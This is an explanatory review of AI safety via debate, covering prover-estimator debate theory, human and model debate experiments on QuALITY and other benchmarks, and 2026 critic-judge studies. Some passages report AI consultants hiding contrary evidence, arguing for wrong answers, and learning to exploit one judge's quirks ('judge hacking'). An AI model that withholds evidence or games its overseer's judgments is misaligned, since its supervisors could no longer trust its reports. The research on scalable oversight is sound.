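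Bob can now answer the argument with 100 steps without knowing where the error is. He says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with being certain that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so on average she gains nothing.

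The paper's practical example is a pull request, a proposed change to a computer program. In an ordinary debate, a reviewer might claim that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute could then narrow to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of it is installed, which a person can look up. This works only if the reviewer can find the bug. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say where bugs are likely, and Alice has to supply enough tests to make the code credible even if he doubts each test a little. If the code is broken but neither of them can locate the fault, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of them is too low.

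### What the protocol guarantees

The completeness result guarantees an honest Alice a minimum expected reward on most questions when *γ* is small. Suppose she can answer every subclaim correctly for all but a fraction *γ* of questions, and her way of splitting the claims is stable (a condition explained below) for all but a fraction *γ*. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2*γ* of the questions, her expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.

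The soundness result limits a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a reply that holds her average reward to at most

Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument may cost an honest Alice her reward but does not help a liar.

Together, the two results show that answering correctly is the better policy, although the difference in reward can be small. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, while one who is right on 80% of questions can earn at most 0.0031 plus *η*. Training has to detect a gap of less than 0.001, when the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1.

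The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, because the debate is supposed to find those answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training has to find him. Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

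### True claims without a stable argument

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cause only small errors about the whole. Let *z* be the list of true answers to the subclaims and *M* the rule that combines them. Take any random list *z*′ in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and every such *z*′,

Pr[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*

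| Argument | Smallest possible *ρ* |
|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies must support a drug, and 66 do | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support a drug, and 50 do | 50 |
| All of 100 steps must be true, and they are | 100 |

In the first case, 17 of the 66 favourable studies, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the second case, a single bad study is enough. Bob could then lie about the conclusion while misstating the probability of each favourable study by only 2%, and Alice would gain little from any one of his errors.

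Some true claims may therefore have no usable argument. Many mathematical proofs fail if any line is wrong, and a narrow majority remains narrow however it is divided. Alice can then lose even though she is right and could answer every subclaim correctly, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from a false one of the same form. But she needs only one stable argument for each claim, and training should lead her to use it if she can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

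They consider stability a natural requirement, since one should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. This is a sensible rule for evaluating evidence, but it leaves most of Barnes and Christiano's concern unresolved. The protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning, but only by also withholding reward from correct answers that lack stable arguments. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theory cannot determine.

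### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

Li and colleagues cover the same class of questions with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds *ρ*, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer by splitting that subclaim in the same way. After *d* rounds, a person checks the remaining subclaim.

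If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and finds a false report about a quarter of the time. In general, each round moves from a false claim to another false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so a debate of *d* rounds exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With three rounds, 99 subclaims per round and *ρ* = 4, that probability is at least 1/64. Three hundred debates would catch the lie about 99% of the time, while checking everything would require judging 970,299 final claims. If Alice is honest and her arguments are sufficiently stable, she wins every debate.

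The guarantee holds for each question, while the soundness of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, the best choice for each side whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs to fit his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though their paper contains no training experiments. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, as long as he understands how the conclusion depends on them.

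They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and the final claims are all different, a checker needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* human judgments to tell a true conclusion from a false one. For the argument with 100 steps, the checker needs at least 80 judgments to be right at least 90% of the time. Splitting the argument into halves does not avoid this, because each split has a sensitivity of 2, which multiplies to 128 over the seven rounds needed to reach single steps.

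The bound assumes that the checker can learn whether a final claim is true only by asking for a human judgment. Bob might need fewer judgments if his own expertise pointed him towards the likely errors. Li and colleagues leave open how a protocol could use such expertise, but doing so is now the main theoretical way around the stability condition.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both roles started from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover had to defend the claim that a given answer was correct. Two much stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims in place of a person.

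Training ran for up to 100 iterations. After each one, the estimator learned from the checker's verdicts to give more accurate probabilities. The prover was updated by reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, which follows the advice to update the estimator (Bob) more often than the prover (Alice).

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated without a steady decline. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters gave similar results, with prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%, although it could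 read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and describe the models as collapsing into degenerate strategies. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion. The prover barely changed, so it did not learn to exploit the estimator, and the sample debate suggests that the models lacked the basic skills the game requires. The theorem assumes that an honest prover can split a claim sensibly and answer every part. If it cannot, the reward carries little information about honesty, and the models would likely fail to learn under almost any protocol.

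The experiment is therefore very weak evidence of how the protocol would work with capable models. Guan and Hou do not regard their results as a refutation, and they name small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. They also did not test obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Such a test would need arguments with deliberately hidden errors, and models that can already break down a claim and estimate probabilities reasonably well. They propose to build those skills first, by training the estimator separately on a curated set of subclaims before the two models compete.

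## Debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

From 2022 to 2024, most experiments on debate used the same test. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story, or had little time to read it, picked one. The debaters know more than the judge because they have read the story, so they don't need to be cleverer. The experimenter knows the right answer and can measure how close the judge comes to the accuracy of someone who has read the story. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael uses the term "sandwiching" for experiments like these, which try to raise a non-expert to an expert's level.

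The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Guan and Hou later used to train small models. Most of the stories are science fiction and run to about 5,000 words, so general knowledge is rarely enough to answer the questions. Experimenters kept two of the four options for each question, the right answer and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. For example, the right answer to a question about an alien ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Most studies from 2023 onwards used the harder questions, which readers with unlimited time got right but most readers got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds.

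In the experiments with model debaters, a program usually checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge could then trust the verified quotations, though not what the debater claimed they meant. The MNIST game's rule requiring debaters to reveal pixels accurately served the same purpose.

### Arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large if the answer was wrong. The 194 judges, recruited online, could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. In some rounds they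 also saw the excerpts, and in others they saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

Judges were right on 63 to 70% of the questions with the story alone, 72 to 74% with the excerpts, and 68 to 72% with the excerpts and the arguments, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong option. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

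Since neither writer had answered the other, the format might have been too short to expose a lie. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. The 16 judges were the better half of a larger group. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. They also disappeared almost entirely when the scoring discouraged judges from answering unless they were at least 75% sure. Bad writing probably wasn't the cause, because two readers who checked a sample rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. (Quanta Magazine later reported that language models wrote the arguments in a 2022 study of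 this kind, but in these two studies people wrote them.)

### Evidence that a consultant can hide

Michael and colleagues changed most of the design in 2023. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they wanted. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and randomly assigned the answer each consultant argued for.

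In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A consultant had twice as much space. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and received the score

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability of the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who continues twice and ends at 90% scores about −0.25. The small charge per round gave judges a reason to stop once they expected to learn little more.

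| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points. This was the first clear sign that debate could help a judge on a realistic task, but the evidence was modest because the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the consultancies began about four months after the debates, with a partly different group of participants. Debates between people were the only format in which the average judge scored better than they would have by answering 50% and stopping immediately.

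The errors suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the lease example, a consultant who claims that the tenant may leave would quote clause 12 and never mention clause 31. The judge can ask for evidence on the other side, but doesn't know which clause to ask about. If none turns up, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist. An opponent who has read the lease can quote clause 31.

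In 46% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence or used it badly. Michael and colleagues therefore expected more skilled experts to make debate more accurate, because they would miss less evidence, and consultancy less accurate, because they would be better at hiding it.

GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough to test this. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the consultant is arguing for the wrong answer.

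### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made model debaters more skilled without training them. Their main method was best-of-N, usually with *N* = 16:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. A copy of the judge model, which cannot see the story, reads each version next to a stock reply from the opponent.
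3. The debater uses the version that gives its answer the highest probability.

No step requires knowing the right answer, so a developer could apply the method to questions whose answers nobody can check. Debates had three rounds and the same overall word limit as consultancies. The strongest debaters and consultants were versions of GPT-4-Turbo.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
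| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% when it could read the story. The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. These judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, whether they could question the experts or only read a finished transcript.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of

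1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

of their debates, with each side of a question assigned to each debater in turn. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 had −60, so the stronger model should win about 76% of the time. Debaters with higher ratings gained more from being assigned the right answer, and when copies of a highly rated debater faced each other, the judge was more accurate. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as they grew more persuasive. The pattern for debate also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as judges.

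Michael and colleagues had predicted this result, which supports the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these questions. The models' earlier training may have contributed, because developers had trained them to be honest and they sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because models conceded less often on it than on other question sets, and they leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

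### Training debaters to win

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that a model already produces. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train debaters on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, but found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to find a clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters.

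They used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate debates from the two previous studies. It then debated copies of itself. At each of its turns, one side produced two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the continuations, became the speech's reward. From the two rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂, Arnesen and colleagues calculated how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

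*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

For debate, *γ* is set to 7. If the judge ends at 80% confidence after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is a preference of about 80% for the first. Training then adjusts the model towards that target with a variant of direct preference optimisation, using only the judge's confidence and no correct answers.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge. Over the second stage of training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points, a small but highly statistically significant gain. The same kind of training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate when evaluating them.

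After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. It ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned, in part, to exploit the quirks of one judge, a mild form of judge hacking.

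### Why the results changed

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a gain and Parrish and colleagues did not. In Michael and colleagues' study, debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, and the judge could ask questions and depended on the debaters for every line of the story. Later results make it possible to check each of these reasons.

Questions from the judge seem to matter least. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether they took part in a debate or only read the transcript. The evidence on debate length is mixed. In the 2023 study, a quarter of the wrong verdicts on human debates came after the judge had stopped the debate at the first round, which suggests that people benefit from hearing replies. But the model judges in Khan and colleagues' tests did best after one or two rounds, and Arnesen and colleagues found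 one-turn debates as useful as two-turn debates.

Debater skill explains some of the difference among the later studies. In 2023, debates between GPT-4 debaters were no better than consultancies, but in 2024, debates between stronger GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16 sampling clearly were. Khan and colleagues also gave human judges debates by weaker models, and the judges' accuracy fell. Skill is less likely to explain the 2022 results, because the arguments came from experienced writers with a financial incentive to persuade.

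Access to the story probably mattered more. The 2022 judges could look things up in the story themselves, and in the first study they could click on an excerpt to go to its place in the text, so arguments had less to add.

The later studies also changed the comparison, testing two advocates against one, whereas Parrish and colleagues had tested arguments and excerpts against the same excerpts alone. Khan and colleagues ran something close to the older comparison by limiting GPT-4-Turbo debaters to quotations. The model judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because any free text helped the side with the wrong answer. On this evidence, the early and later findings are compatible. In both, judges benefited from seeing the best passages for each answer, and the debaters' commentary either did not help or made judgments less accurate.

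### A consultant who must argue for the wrong answer

How easily debate beats consultancy depends on how far the judge trusts the consultants. If a judge believes a share *h* of the consultants who argue for the right answer and a share *d* of those who argue for the wrong one, and each kind is equally common, the judge's accuracy is

(*h* + 1 − *d*) / 2

A judge who believes every consultant is right half of the time, however knowledgeable the consultants are. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the consultants are honest, a judge who believes 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time, by believing every honest consultant and 80% of the dishonest ones. The low score of 54% therefore reflects the judge's gullibility as much as the lack of an opponent. The decline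 in accuracy as consultants became more persuasive was also partly arithmetic, because accuracy must approach 50% as the share of consultants the judge believes approaches 100%. Debate avoids this particular weakness because the judge cannot agree with both sides.

This objection applies less to the results with human judges. People who judged consultancies in the same study were right 78% of the time, so they were far less credulous, and debate was still ten percentage points more accurate.

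Arnesen and colleagues dealt with the problem by fine-tuning their judge to be less trusting and by adding two fairer comparisons. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer separately, and the experimenter averages the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. Averaged over training, accuracy was 68% for ordinary consultancy, 72% for ensembled consultancy, 75% for double consultancy and 77% for debate. Most of debate's nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from giving the judge a case for each answer and letting it compare them. At most two points came from the debaters' replies to each other or from training against an opponent.

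In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes letting the model choose its own answer, as it normally would outside an experiment. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the story, so a judge who accepted its choice would have done much better than the judge of a debate. Accepting the model's choice works only if the model gives the answer it believes, and a supervisor cannot assume that it does. Kenton and colleagues included open consultancy in their 2024 experiments.

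Assigning sides is useful because it fixes the accuracy of guessing at 50% in both formats and produces enough dishonest arguments to show how well an opponent protects the judge from them. But it cannot show how debate compares with ordinary RLHF, where the model may be usually right and only occasionally misleading.

### Finding quotations or judging arguments

A more basic objection is that these experiments test retrieval. Two debaters search a long story for relevant passages, a program guarantees that the passages are real, and the judge reads them. The judge may do better because an opponent supplies the missing quotation, without getting any better at assessing arguments.

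Much of the evidence supports this reading. Judges did well with quotations alone, and Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was then easier. In a survey of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In two thirds of the debates that were judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had used evidence poorly. The one-turn debates and double consultancies in Arnesen and colleagues' study also support it, because neither side could respond to the other and the judge's accuracy fell little or not at all.

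The results are still meaningful despite this objection, because choosing what to quote requires understanding the story and the opponent's case. The debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, while the consultancies revealed 5.8% and led to more wrong verdicts. The amount of text judges saw therefore cannot explain why they did better in debates, where competition produced a more useful selection of quotes. Similarly, when Arnesen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for winning, it presented more evidence even though it was not rewarded for quoting.

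Hidden evidence is also a practical problem for supervision. A person who asks a model to summarise thousands of documents cannot read them all, and the model may leave out the ones that contradict its conclusion. An opponent with the same documents could present the missing ones, but this helps only if someone can check that they are authentic. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to depend on such checks. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge who has never seen the original could not tell.

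For capability gaps, however, the objection is largely correct, because a judge who already has all the material learns nothing new from a quotation. Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden text before settling on QuALITY. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than GPT-4 alone on nine of ten sets of questions, and a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judges of the time weighed arguments too poorly, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

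## Debates in which the judge sees the question and the answer

In the experiments with hidden stories, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments should also test judges that are less capable than the debaters, which is closer to the situation of people supervising superhuman systems.

A capability gap is harder to set up than a hidden text, because the experimenter has to show that the judge is worse at the task than the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore first measured each judge's accuracy on the topics, which also recorded what the judge believed before hearing any argument.

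### Nine sets of questions, four judges

Khan and colleagues had seen no benefit from debate when no text was hidden from the judge, but they had tried few judges. Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two possible answers.

| Type | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation that only the debaters see |
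| Text only, nothing hidden | GPQA without the explanation; MMLU (school and college subjects); TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models into falsehoods); PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems); GSM8K (school mathematics, with solutions written as code) |
| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

The debaters in the main experiments were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each debate had three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, and each used the most persuasive of four drafts.

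Debate beat ordinary consultancy, the easy baseline, on all three types of question. Comparing debate with direct question answering gave a less favourable picture. When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B gained from debate, though all four did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
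|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference on them. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything from the debates, and that there was no capability gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the informative judges. Debate produced one modest gain across those two, and its *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence given the number of comparisons.

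Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided incorrectly, 12 about PrOntoQA's logic problems and 12 about TruthfulQA's questions. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Half of the TruthfulQA errors came from ambiguous questions. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, and asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either had no effect or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions, and they suggest fine-tuning models to judge.

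### When the consultant picks the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy and a matching format, open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose itself and the other must oppose it. They reused existing transcripts instead of generating new arguments, selecting those in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro chose when asked directly. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

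In open consultancy, the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Accuracy alone understates this problem. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, a judge that accepted every answer would be right 84% of the time but would reward wrong answers as much as right ones. Training the consultant on that judge's verdicts would reinforce whatever mistakes it already made.

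Judges followed the model's choice less often in open debate than in open consultancy. They were slightly less accurate when that choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate than in open consultancy, and they were less accurate when the text was hidden. A developer who only wants an answer would therefore do as well or better with consultancy, while one who wants to train the model has reason to prefer debate. Where open debate lowers accuracy, this is partly because the opponent must attack correct answers too. Kenton and colleagues proposed letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one.

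### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues gave the critic this freedom in their experiments of May 2026:

1. A proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution, declares whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. Both write two rounds of speeches, each round at the same time.
4. A weaker model from the same developer reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

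The main baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. There are also two shorter formats. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other it also sees the critic's opening statement. The experiment used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid exactly. Programs are checked against hidden tests, and grids against the known answer.

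Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Let *a* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and *d* the number of incorrect ones it rejects. Let *b* be the incorrect solutions it accepts and *c* the correct ones it rejects. Then

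macro-F1 = ½ · [ 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) + 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) ]

Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them correct:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Incorrect solutions accepted (of 30) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After consultancy | 63 | 18 | 75% | 0.66 |
| After debate | 63 | 9 | 84% | 0.81 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.41 |
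| Tosses a coin | 35 | 15 | 50% | 0.48 |

For the judge after consultancy, *a* = 63, *b* = 18, *c* = 7 and *d* = 12. The two fractions are 126/151 = 0.83 and 24/49 = 0.49, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.66. A judge that accepts everything would score only five points lower in accuracy but 25 points lower in macro-F1.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The percentage after each model's name is the share of problems it solves alone. The last column shows the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer.

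| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Grids | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Grids | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
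| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers, while the share of verdicts that rejected a correct answer fell by less than two points. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards faulty reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The improvement did not come from giving the judge more to read alone. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues added a second, independent consultant, which brought no significant gain for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

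In the three successful pairings, the rebuttals added almost nothing, as the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, leaving out the later speeches cut the estimated cost from about six cents per problem to two. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to verdicts on finished models, since later speeches might still be useful in training, which Kenton and colleagues studied in 2026.

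In an earlier experiment on another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, debate raised the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers to 90%, compared with 30% when it saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues blamed the benchmark, where code that matched the task description could still fail the tests. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. They corrected the set but ran their main experiments on other data. Their explanation is plausible, but the positive results therefore come from benchmarks chosen partly for the quality of their labels.

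### What separated success from failure

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The test of the condition on the critic compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that saw only the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three successful pairings. In the other two, it scored slightly lower for gpt-oss and 0.7 points higher for the small Qwen models. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone is not enough for a pairing to succeed.

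A problem called "Construct a tree" shows how a good objection can work. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that none exists. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. A judge without a critic retraced the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. A root with two children has subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, the minimum for three nodes, so the program should have ruled out a total of 3. The judge could find this error by adding three numbers, without solving the problem.

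In a similar case, the gpt-oss judge accepted an incorrect program with 99% confidence, even though the critic had named an input on which it failed. The program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the transcripts behind correct verdicts to see how often the judges did their own checking. The judges in the three successful pairings did so in 91 to 100% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No person verified these classifications. Both conditions were also unmet in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show that each is necessary.

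A further experiment casts doubt on how much the checking contributed. Elasky and colleagues took the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge or its instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
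| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. This made the smaller judge reject correct solutions in consultancy, which accounts for about half of the 14 points, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The scores after debate barely changed, whichever judge read the transcript. In all the successful pairings, they were also within three points of the critic's own score, as one would expect if the judge mostly adopted the critic's opinion.

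Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came close to this reading themselves in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a revised account from June 2026. They wrote that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. The smaller Qwen3.5 judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, since critics err on the harder ones.

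### Mathematics

The June account added olympiad mathematics, with answers marked right or wrong by the final result alone. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
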